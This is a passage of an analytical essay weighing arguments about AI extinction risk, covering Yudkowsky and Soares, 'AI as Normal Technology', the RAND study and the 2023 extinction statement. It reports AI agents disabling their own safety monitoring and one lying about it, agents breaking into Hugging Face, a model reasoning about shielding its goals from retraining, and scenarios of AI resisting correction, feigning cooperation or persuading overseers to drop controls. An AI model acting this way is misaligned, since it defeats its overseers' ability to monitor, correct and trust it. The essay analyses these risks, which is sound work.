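All of this evidence comes from systems that people can still test and retrain. It supports a modest version of the second step, that training sometimes produces goals nobody intended and developers can't always tell when it has. The book's argument depends on a stronger version, that developers will almost certainly fail with a superintelligence. The experiments of 2026 make that harder to believe, but they can't rule it out, because a superintelligence might recognise a test and pass it for its own reasons.

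### Why an AI might resist correction

Yudkowsky and Soares think they can predict some of a superintelligence's behaviour without knowing its goals, because money, computers and energy help with nearly any project. In *Instrumental Convergence*, they compare this to drivers, who have many different destinations but almost all stop for fuel. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* had already argued in 2014 that an AI would have no natural lust for power but would still have an incentive to acquire resources that humanity is using.

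Russell's point about the off switch also applies to changing an AI's goal, because an AI that receives a new goal will stop working on the old one. People who try to correct the AI are therefore in its way, even if it doesn't hate them, just as a village can be in the way of a company that wants to build a reservoir.

OpenAI has disclosed behaviour that looks a little like this. By mid-October 2026 the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. A few days later it described two more recent cases, which ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the agents might simply have been too persistent, but it was not satisfied with any explanation it had.

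As MIRI predicted, these agents treated a safeguard as one more obstacle. But there is no sign that they wanted power for some lasting purpose. A welder who turns off a smoke alarm to finish a job isn't planning to burn the building down, but it may burn down anyway. Such agents could likewise cause harm without intending to, which is a good reason to worry about them, though the book gives a different one.

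*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026), by the safety lab Apollo Research, reports behavior closer to the book's prediction. The model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, without prompting, about how its actions during training will affect future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. If a model with the wrong goals behaved well in training to avoid having them changed, its developers would see little bad behavior to correct.

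None of this shows that an AI would try to take everything. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review the argument that advanced AI will seek power and say it holds only under certain assumptions. An important assumption is that the AI's goals are open-ended.

AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* explains why an AI that always maximises some quantity would come into conflict with others whose goals look harmless. Such an AI has a reason to control anything that could affect that quantity, which may be everything. Suppose one person wants all things to be red and another wants all things to be cubes. They could settle on red cubes, but while resources are limited, one will want to spend the money on paint and the other on saws.

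Most goals that people know of can be satisfied with limited resources. Someone who wants a quiet retirement by the sea, for instance, doesn't need endless land or money. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests that some unintended AI goals may also take few resources to satisfy. If a model prefers not to be retired, for example, its developers might keep it available or let it go on writing a blog. Redwood accepts that this won't work indefinitely, because an AI with modest goals might still take control once it was vastly more powerful than humanity.

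Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have many strange goals, and a single goal that can never be fully satisfied is enough to make it want everything. Suppose it has 100 goals, each with a 95% chance of being fully satisfiable. If those chances are independent, the chance that all 100 goals are fully satisfiable is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. They probably aren't independent, though, because the same training shaped all of the goals.

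The same reasoning can work in humanity's favour. An AI with 100 goals has 100 chances to care at least slightly about people, and a superintelligence that controlled the solar system could keep everyone alive with a tiny fraction of its resources. *Its Favorite Things* replies that AI is unlikely to care about people even a little, and that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem.

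That argument would be convincing if an AI got its goals at random, since few possible goals involve people. But developers train AI on human writing and reward it for helping humans, so some concern for people is among the likelier things it would learn. It might learn a distorted version and keep people alive in conditions none of them would choose. That could still be an existential catastrophe, even though it would not kill everyone.

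The third step is therefore persuasive for an AI with open-ended goals and no concern for people. There is much more disagreement about whether a superintelligence would be like that, which depends heavily on how well developers do at the second step.

### Who would win?

Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* considers what would happen if AI systems turned on people, leaving aside why they might. The systems in its example have roughly human abilities in research and planning, and they cooperate with each other. The essay concludes that even without superintelligence, "we'd be in trouble". Software is easy to copy, so a company with enough computers could run a very large number of such systems at once.

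But a clever AI wouldn't necessarily be powerful. In Go, both players see the whole board and take turns. An AI in conflict with humanity would begin with few factories and no army, and it would depend on people for electricity. It would need real experiments to invent new technology, and some of these are slow however clever the experimenter is. Some researchers also doubt that it is physically possible to kill every human, even on purpose.

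A capable AI could avoid this problem by waiting. If it expected to lose, it would have good reason to cooperate while people gave it more factories, money and weapons to manage, which many companies and armies are already keen to do. People could learn little from its good behaviour during that time.

Waiting would also be risky for the AI. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people might build a rival superintelligence in the meantime, which might push a young AI to act too early. If it failed, people would get a very clear warning and another chance. This weakens the claim that humanity gets only one try.

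Other AI systems might also help people stop a hostile one. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answers that several superintelligences could form a coalition and divide the world's resources among themselves. That could happen only if none of them cared enough about people to object, so this answer relies on the earlier steps of the argument.

The argument also depends heavily on how people define superintelligence. MIRI uses the word for AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including military ones, so such an AI would win a war almost by definition. The main disagreement is about whether any system could get that far ahead before people noticed and responded.

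### Catastrophes without a hostile AI

AI could also contribute to human extinction without any hostile goals of its own. Before he recruited Gowers, Tsimerman had written about this with Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies the ways AI could lead to the deaths of all or nearly all humans according to who, if anyone, intended to kill. It illustrates each class with a story.

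| Who intends to kill | Critch and Tsimerman's story |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Machines replace people as workers, customers and voters, and farmland gives way to solar panels until people starve |
| A state | Automated defences answer each border violation with a larger attack, until there is a world war |
| An institution | Robotics companies fight their own governments, and one desperate company releases a deadly pathogen |
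| Individuals | Terrorists use AI to plan and carry out an attack on all of humanity |
| AI itself | AI systems take control, stop needing people and use them as raw material |

A story that fits more than one class goes in the highest row that fits. An attempt to kill some people that ends up killing nearly everyone counts as intentional, as it would in many murder trials. The book's argument belongs in the last row.

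The story about terrorists is the clearest example of deliberate misuse. The AI does exactly what its users want, so better alignment with the user would make things worse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) argues that one motivated person with AI could potentially do what used to take teams of experts. Very few people want to kill everyone, but this route needs only one capable group. It does not require the book's first three steps, though the group would still have to succeed against defenders who would also have AI.

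The story about robotics companies is partly about concentration of power. In it, the companies' robots can mine, manufacture and defend the company without outside help, and the staff become more loyal to their employer than to their country. Rulers have always needed soldiers and workers, who can refuse to obey, and a ruler with enough robots would need far fewer of them. Even well-meaning people could be dangerous with that much power. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes the argument that people who broadly agree about what is good today might, with much more power, choose futures that others would consider catastrophic.

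In the story where nobody intends to kill anyone, people lose influence gradually, and many of the changes seem like improvements. Robots are patient friends, and some countries give them legal rights. AI politicians govern well, and the economy grows. Eventually robots do most of the buying and voting, and growing food becomes less profitable than powering machines. By the time people protest, they have no economic or political power.

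This story is the hardest to believe as a route to extinction. Voters would have to give away their majority before they saw the danger, and nearly every country would have to make the same mistake. Critch and Tsimerman offer their stories as possibilities and don't estimate how likely they are. A milder version, like the slow loss of control that Sienicki and Sienicki describe, is easier to imagine. Grey and Segerie include dependence on AI among what they call systemic risks, along with concentrated power and mass unemployment. Critch and Tsimerman's classification covers only killing, so it leaves out both dependence on AI and permanent dictatorship.

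Finding a flaw in the book's argument doesn't show that AI is safe, because these routes would remain. They also need different remedies. An AI that reliably obeys its owner would solve much of the problem that worries Yudkowsky and Soares, but it would also be very useful to a dictator.

### From a plausible argument to near-certainty

The book's conclusion follows only if all four steps hold, so their probabilities multiply. Each probability must be estimated assuming that the earlier steps are true, as in Ng's estimate of extinction risk.

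| Probability of each step | Probability of all four |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 6% |
| 80% | about 41% |
| 90% | about 66% |
| 97.4% | about 90% |

To reach MIRI's 90%, a person would need to be more than 97% sure, on average, of each of these four steps. The evidence is far too weak to support that much confidence. AI agents clearly pursue goals within a task, but it is uncertain whether they will develop lasting goals of their own. Training does go wrong, but *Teaching Claude Why* shows that it can work better than the book suggests. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence's goals would be open-ended, or how quickly it could gain physical power.

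Suppose someone gives the four steps probabilities of 90%, 60%, 60% and 80%. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance that all four hold is only about 26%. If the same person also gives a 50% chance that anyone builds superintelligence this century with methods like today's, the chance of extinction by this route falls to about 13%. These numbers are invented, and a person can make almost any claim look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps and giving each a cautious probability. Still, anyone who defends an overall estimate of 90% has to explain why the doubts about each step are so small.

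Yudkowsky and Soares think a good outcome requires developers to hit a narrow target on the first serious attempt, while almost any miss leads to the same disaster, so not knowing the details isn't reassuring. But this assumes that most misses are fatal, which is what people dispute about the third step. If nobody can predict what a superintelligence will value, that is also a reason to be less sure that it will value nothing about people.

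More careful argument may narrow the disagreement, but it won't produce a measured probability. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and that people in the industry exchange estimates of different outcomes. Some estimates cover only extinction, while others include lesser disasters.

Taking the danger seriously doesn't require being nearly certain of it. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive is enough to justify urgent research and precautions. Gowers supports Tsimerman's institute for a similar reason. If mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

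A 0.5% chance that AI kills all 8 billion people by 2050 would mean about 40 million expected deaths, slightly more than the forecast for antibiotic resistance, even without counting future generations. Someone could therefore think MIRI's estimate is more than a hundred times too high and still consider AI as large a problem as antibiotic resistance.

The exact probability matters more when governments choose a remedy. If extinction is more than 90% likely, stopping superintelligence development everywhere is worth almost any sacrifice, including years of delay to new medicines. At 1%, safety research and better monitoring are easy to justify, but the case for a worldwide halt would depend on how long it delayed new medicines, how well governments could enforce it and how much they valued people not yet born.

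## "AI as Normal Technology" and the RAND extinction study: the argument that the risk is smaller

Someone can accept that AI training often goes wrong and still doubt that a misaligned system would gain enough power to kill everyone. The best-known version of this doubt comes from Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral student there, in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. The same spring, a RAND team led by the scientist Michael Vermeer studied whether AI could wipe out humanity and concluded that doing so would be very hard but not impossible.

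Narayanan and Kapoor also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so "normal" here doesn't mean unimportant. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades while people stay in control of it, and they reject the idea of AI as something like a separate, superintelligent species.

### From invention to adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four things that people often lump together as "AI progress". Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the product's spread through society, which may require new laws and new ways of organising work. In an example from Jotwell, a site where law professors review recent scholarship, creating the next version of a language model is invention, using it to build a better research tool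 for lawyers is innovation, and getting law firms to take up the tool widely is diffusion.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most of AI's benefits and harms come from its use, so a laboratory breakthrough changes little until people have built products and learned to use them. Each stage takes time, for different reasons.

Products develop slowly when mistakes can cause serious harm. By playing against itself, AlphaZero learned within hours to play chess better than any human. Driverless cars improved in a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. But this took more than two decades because driving mistakes can kill people.

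Hospitals have good reason to be slow too. The software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One clue it had learned to use was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. That predicted sepsis well in old patient records but was useless as a warning, because the doctor had already spotted the problem.

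Companies also have to reorganise. Electricity saved American factory owners little money until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and trained workers differently. Much of the knowledge in an organisation is not written down, so an AI system can't simply read it.

### How fast are people adopting AI?

In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it infrequently. It accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week for the average worker. This raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that an hour's work with AI produced about a quarter more than an hour without it.

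Generative AI reached 40% of adults in two years, while personal computers reached only 20% in three. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a PC was expensive and a chatbot is often free, and that the comparison doesn't account for how many hours people spent using each.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, makes a similar objection to the famous figure of 100 million ChatGPT users within two months. It says that ChatGPT apparently took another year to reach 200 million, so average growth fell from 50 million new users a month to about 8 million. The early users were curious people trying it out, and two months is too short for anyone to reorganise their work around a new tool.

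The guide also cites a survey of American doctors in which the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Almost a year after the release of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day.

But the use of thinking models then rose dramatically because OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched to them automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as an example of the product work that adoption requires. It also shows that slow adoption can speed up suddenly if the obstacle is that users have to select the model from a menu.

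Software developers have changed their habits faster than doctors. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI's effect on real software engineering was hard to measure but apparently modest. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) says that by May 2026 Anthropic was reporting that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software. An AI company can adopt AI unusually easily because its staff know the technology well, can test code by running it, and don't need a medical regulator's permission. Adoption at AI companies also matters most for the forecasts in which AI speeds up its own development.

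In the wider economy, Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast has held up better. Their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, cites the writer Derek Thompson, who agrees with them about jobs. Thompson points out that American economic growth has been average, unemployment is below 5%, and employment and wages are rising even in some jobs that seemed easy to automate. But these figures only count against people who predicted mass job losses by now, since someone who expects AI to replace most workers in 2029 would also expect fairly normal unemployment in 2026.

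### Control without relying on alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable, with no obvious limit. The danger they describe is that more capable AI gains more power and people then lose control of it. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody could stop a superintelligence from gaining power, so the outcome depends entirely on its goals. Narayanan and Kapoor want to stop AI from gaining dangerous amounts of power, whatever its goals are.

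A bank doesn't rely on every cashier being honest. It limits what each cashier can do, requires a second signature for large payments and checks the accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest similar controls for AI:

- giving a system access only to the data and tools that its task requires;
- monitoring what it does, and stopping it automatically if it crosses a limit;
- making its actions reversible where possible;
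- using simpler, more reliable AI systems to oversee more capable ones.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues against having a person approve every action an AI takes, because the person would soon approve actions without checking them, or a competitor would skip the check. The 2025 guide says that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that alignment is a weak defence against misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from someone trying to steal passwords. Email filters and secure browsers can stop the theft without any information about the user.

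"AI as Normal Technology" argues that a badly misaligned system would usually fail long before anyone trusted it with something important. Its example is a robot sent to the store to get paperclips as quickly as possible. If the robot ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Companies also have commercial reasons to be careful. The driverless car company Waymo had a better safety record than its rivals Cruise and Uber and was more successful. Cruise lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its driverless car unit.

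"AI as Normal Technology" also describes a case where the market didn't reward companies for protecting users. Social media companies competed to make their feeds more compelling, and a social problem is much harder to trace to a feed than a crash is to a car. AI companies will probably have weaker reasons to prevent harms that are just as hard to trace.

A system that conceals its aims is harder to detect than the clumsy robot. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have shown some deceptive behaviour, but consider this an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, use other AI systems to look for deception, and rely on further safeguards if those checks fail.

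The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is good evidence both for and against this argument. OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test, before any customer had adopted them, which is a problem for the view that most of the risk arises in deployment. But ordinary monitoring, which OpenAI had left off, would probably have caught them. Relying on ordinary controls seems sound for today's agents, but it depends on companies being more careful than OpenAI was.

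It could also fail against a much more capable AI. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will do much better than trained people, especially those using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are wrong about persuasion, many of the controls they propose become weaker, because an AI could talk its supervisors into removing them.

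The essay leaves out military AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor say needs a separate analysis. An army might give AI control of weapons because it fears an enemy that has already done so, and slow adoption in hospitals would not protect against that.

### Resilience or restrictions

Slow adoption by organisations does little to stop criminals and terrorists. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their 2026 essay that an attacker doesn't have to go through that process. Someone who wants to break into a hospital's computers needs one working tool and no staff training. The risk of misuse therefore depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society can cope with attacks.

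Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should spend much more on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and adapt to it. When computer worms caused billions of dollars in damage across the internet, companies paid people to report flaws, made browsers and operating systems safer, and got better at installing updates. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. Programs that find software flaws automatically have been free for years and are used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. To guard against biological attacks, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. These measures would work whether or not the attacker had used AI.

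The alternative is nonproliferation, which means limiting who can build or obtain powerful AI. That works reasonably well for nuclear weapons because they require enriched uranium, which is hard to make. AI has no equivalent, since the main techniques are widely known and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. Strict limits would therefore require governments to control more and more of what people build and publish. Limits could also leave everyone dependent on a few models with the same flaws, much as widespread dependence on Microsoft Windows helped worms spread in the 2000s.

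A delay of a few months is worth having, but mainly if defenders use it to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could give defenders that time. But they also admit that resilience requires competent government, with agencies and legislators working together, and that the United States isn't very good at this. Governments' record of underfunding their plans against antibiotic resistance is also discouraging.

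The choice between the two policies also depends on who is right about superintelligence. Making powerful models widely available helps defenders and prevents a few companies from gaining too much power, but Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that it could make a superintelligence harder to control. They still favor doing so cautiously, while being ready to change the policy.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that probabilities can't settle how large the risk is, because AI catastrophes have no track record and nobody has a precise model of how one would happen. It calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. An asteroid is a similar case. In early 2025 astronomers gave 2024 YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, but it was already either on course or not, and further measurements settled which.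 The chance of nuclear war is different, because it depends on decisions that nobody has made yet.

This is a good reason to fund research, but not to rank the risk low in the meantime. A 2% chance of impact was the right figure for planning until astronomers had better measurements. Better measurements of AI may arrive later than people need them.

### What if AI does the adopting?

In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) argues that the dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, only better, in which case there will be no jobs left for people. Theahura sees no reason to think any human ability is out of AI's reach, including managing other AI systems.

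Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute this summary, since they expect slow change even if AI gets much more capable. But theahura's point about management is a serious objection to their view. Electrification was slow because people had to redesign factories and retrain workers. An AI that could manage a company might do much of the redesigning itself. Someone could also found a company staffed almost entirely by AI, with no old habits to change, and take customers from existing ones.

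It would still face some delays. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) uses medicine as an example. AI may greatly speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan would like to make trials faster too. A company that could ignore the law would face fewer delays, as would an AI system that had escaped its owners.

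Their November 2026 article announces a new research organisation. In the original 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor mentioned self-improving AI only briefly. Now they and Bommasani "take RSI seriously" (recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research) and plan to measure progress towards it. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. They also call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central.

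The first tests by Kapoor and colleagues suggest that AI can't yet do open-ended research. Expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. Kapoor and colleagues think there is a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to check and its performance on tasks where it isn't. That would explain much of what happened in 2026. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program, so AI can make many attempts and learn which ones worked, which isn't possible with a hospital's ten-year plan.

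AI's recent results in mathematics and software are therefore strong evidence about invention but weaker evidence about adoption. A correct proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture doesn't make it easier to get a sepsis tool into a hospital. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote to the 2025 guide that "our whole thesis might be wrong", and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They add that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about nearly everything. Faster invention could therefore matter a great deal to their argument, even though the argument is mainly about adoption.

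Some people who expect slower change still take this possibility seriously. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces a discussion between two AI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he gives about a 20% chance that AI will set off an "intelligence explosion" before 2029 and become more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. They agreed that their estimates were not hugely different and that society needs a plan in either case.

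Another objection is that the future Narayanan expects isn't very normal. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an interview in which he seemed to describe company bosses handing most or all of their big decisions to AI. A boss who approves whatever the AI recommends is close to the rubber stamp that he and Kapoor warn about. Even if adoption takes decades, it might therefore still end in the slow loss of control that Sienicki and Sienicki describe.

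### Could AI physically kill everyone?

In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), Vermeer describes his RAND study of whether AI could cause human extinction, a much narrower question than whether AI is dangerous. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician began with the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out. They then tried to disprove it. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and didn't count the collapse of civilisation if anyone survived.

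The team considered how an AI might exploit three dangers that people already worry about.

| Route | Could it kill everyone? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not | People are too dispersed, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all farmland |
| Engineered pandemic | Plausibly | Some communities would isolate themselves |
| Climate change | Not with carbon dioxide, but possibly with much stronger greenhouse gases | The AI would have to evade international monitoring |

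A disease that killed 99.99% of 8 billion people would leave 800,000 alive, and one that killed 99.9999% would still leave 8,000. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually rebuild the population, so an AI trying to cause extinction would also have to find and kill survivors in hiding.

The team concluded that an AI would have to meet four conditions to cause human extinction: adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems involved, persuade people to help it while hiding its plans for long enough, and keep running after the people who maintained it were dead. Vermeer thinks developers could plausibly create an AI that meets all four, perhaps without intending to, so he considers extinction very difficult to cause but not absurd.

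The finding that extinction may be possible is better supported than the finding that it would be hard to cause. The team needed only one workable route to show that people can't rule extinction out. To show that AI would nearly always fail, they would have to consider every route, including those that depend on technology no one has invented. In 1900, a careful study of how an enemy could destroy a city in one day would have covered fire and artillery but not nuclear fission, which scientists discovered in 1938. A superintelligence might find something equally unfamiliar, or it might find nothing because no such route exists, and we can't learn which from a study of known dangers.

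Requiring an AI to adopt extinction as an objective may also be too strict, since Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to kill people only because they are in its way. Vermeer is right that the last survivors would be hard to kill by accident, but an AI that kept expanding for centuries might eventually need the land they lived on.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* makes a related objection. If people permanently lost control, an AI could have billions of years to carry out its plans and would no longer need to hide them. Survivors on a remote island would have to stay safe indefinitely. This considerably weakens the RAND study's reassurance. But it doesn't show that people will lose control, and Narayanan and Kapoor's case rests on preventing that.

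For anyone who cares mainly about people now alive, extinction is also an odd threshold. Vermeer's team concluded that firing every nuclear weapon on Earth would be cataclysmic but would probably leave survivors, so it didn't count as extinction. Yet a disease that killed 99.99% of people would cause almost as many deaths as one that killed everybody. The study offers some reassurance about humanity's future, but almost none that AI won't cause a disaster worse than any in history.

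Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development, because people would lose its benefits to avoid a very uncertain danger. He prefers to reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most potent greenhouse gases, watch for pandemics and fund AI safety research. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) argues that if AI helped someone build a deadly virus, the direct hazard would be the virus. If such a virus is possible, someone might eventually build it without AI, so he would put more effort into public health.

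That is a good argument for public health, but AI might add more risk than it implies. A virus that arrives ten years sooner may arrive before the vaccines that could stop it. AI could also let many more people try to make one. Better public health would do little about an AI that seeks power for itself, a worry that Benthall treats separately.

### Checkpoints on the way to extinction

In the 2023 Noema essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, from Google and universities in Montreal, argue that people would have plenty of warning before a rogue superintelligence could cause their extinction. They consider this possible but very unlikely. They point out that AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and repairs, much as people depend on plants for oxygen. A superintelligence would presumably notice this and want to keep people alive.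 Several visible changes would have to happen before it could do without them, and people could intervene at each one.

| Checkpoint | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Machines run the whole supply chain, from mines to chip factories | Not passed |
| AI has autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction | No public sign of this |
| AI infrastructure expands | Passed, though people still decide what to build |
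| AI manipulates people into building power plants or using weapons for it | Not passed, but models already deceive people in smaller ways |

Physical work is still the biggest obstacle. Richards and colleagues expected robots to develop more slowly than software, and so far they have. Even Erdil forecasts only that, by the end of 2027, AI will control robots well enough to do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. A system that needs people to mine copper and mend power lines would take an enormous risk by killing them.

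AI's reasoning has changed much more. The essay said in 2023 that models sometimes failed to make critical logical inferences. In 2026, a model proved a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for years. Models have also become harder to supervise. One of the OpenAI agents that weakened the company's safety monitoring falsely denied doing so. This deception is far more limited than tricking a government into building power plants, but it is the kind of behaviour the fourth checkpoint covers.

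The checkpoints also help only if someone is willing to halt when they are reached. Companies have built many data centres since 2023, and they treated the expansion as a business opportunity, not a reason to reconsider. They would probably welcome an automated mine or chip factory for the same reason. An AI could behave well until people had built what it needed.

An AI's dependence on people also wouldn't keep them in charge. Farmers depend on their cows but still control them. An AI that needed human workers would have reason to keep them alive and to stop them from refusing to work.

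### What evidence would count?

People often use evidence about one stage of AI's development to argue about another. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, based on the essay of the same name, Narayanan uses programming to illustrate the stages. The last column of the table below lists measures that he and Kapoor discuss in the essay.

| Stage | Example | Useful measure |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Scores on standard tests |
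| Product | An AI code editor | Trials with professionals doing realistic work |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Hours of use, and for which tasks |
| Adaptation | Extremely personalised software | Productivity and changes in jobs |

Another famous proof would be little evidence about the last two stages, and a disappointing new model wouldn't show that adoption will be slow. Narayanan and Kapoor complained when people disappointed by GPT-5 became more sympathetic to their essay.

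Their case would look much weaker if companies run by AI began to outcompete established ones, or if hospitals and banks began to let AI make important decisions without checking them. It would also weaken if expert reviewers started to accept papers that AI agents had written alone, or if AI clearly beat teams of trained people at forecasting elections. The most damaging evidence would be an agent that got past good controls that were switched on, which the Hugging Face agents didn't have to do.

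The argument that the risk is smaller would be stronger if AI improved rapidly for several more years and people still used it cautiously for high-stakes work. Further support would come from tests in which monitors reliably caught agents trying to evade them, and from evidence that defenders were fixing software flaws faster than attackers could exploit them.

Evidence that isolated communities could survive a severe pandemic for many years would strengthen Vermeer's conclusion about extinction. A realistic route to extinction that he hadn't considered would weaken it, as would rapid progress towards factories that can run and repair themselves.

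Some of this evidence is hard to get because companies decide what to publish. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to require reports of harmful incidents and protect whistleblowers. They think these policies would be useful whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology.

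## The 2023 extinction statement and official lists of risks

The best-known public warning about AI and extinction is a single sentence, which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. It states that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", with pandemics and nuclear war as examples. Hundreds of scientists, executives and other public figures signed it.

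According to its preamble, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was kept short because experts found it hard to voice concern about AI's most severe risks. A brief statement could open up discussion and let them see how many others shared the concern. An open letter in March 2023 had called for a six-month pause in AI development, which gave people who feared extinction but opposed a pause a reason not to sign. The May statement avoided this problem by proposing no policy.

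### Who signed and who didn't

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, signed the statement. So did the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Stuart Russell, Bill Gates and several scientists at Chinese universities also signed.

Some signatories knew more about the other dangers than about AI. Angela Kane had been the United Nations' High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, and the climate scientist Alan Robock studies how smoke from a nuclear war would cool the planet. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also mentions professors who study pandemics. They have no obvious reason to play down their own subjects, so their signatures suggest that the comparison isn't absurd, although they have no special knowledge of how likely AI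 is to cause a catastrophe.

Meta's leaders had not signed the statement. Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, still disagrees with the signatories. Axios quotes him as saying an AI catastrophe is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", although he thinks any estimate is a wild guess. Andrew Ng was sceptical too.

The signatories had heard many of the same arguments, so their hundreds of signatures are not hundreds of separate pieces of evidence. Similarly, if a hundred doctors sign a letter about one drug trial, their evidence still comes from a single trial.

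### What "alongside" means

People who put two dangers alongside each other think that both deserve priority, but they don't necessarily think that the two are equally likely, equally close or equally deserving of money. The signatories agreed only to the one-sentence statement. The press release went further, with a headline that put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War".

The comparison is also lopsided, because it sets extinction from AI against pandemics and nuclear wars of every size. Someone might think nuclear war is ten times as likely as extinction from AI, but expect such a war to kill a tenth of humanity. The expected deaths would then be equal, so this person could still sign the statement.

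The sentence also leaves open how AI would cause extinction. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, a reply published the same day, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) took the statement as a warning about an AI that acts on its own. They argued that people misusing AI would cause the same harms sooner. A signatory could accept this and still support the statement, because a virus that terrorists designed with AI would also be a risk of extinction from AI.

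Their main objection was about urgency. They argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, the companies should shut down their data centres at once. If runaway AI was still some way off, the harms AI was already causing should come first. A signatory could answer, as Russell did with his asteroid, that even a distant danger may need work now. The objection is stronger against anyone who thinks preventing extinction should come before all other work on AI.

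Tim Miller, who co-directed a centre for AI ethics at the University of Melbourne, told the Australian publication Information Age that comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war was "ridiculous". Either of those could happen tomorrow, he said, while the most powerful AI merely predicted sequences of words. Miller was right that no AI in 2023 could have caused extinction. But companies have since turned systems that predict words into agents, some of which broke into Hugging Face. These agents are still far from being able to overpower humanity, and the International AI Safety Report judged in 2026 that current systems could not cause people to lose control of AI.

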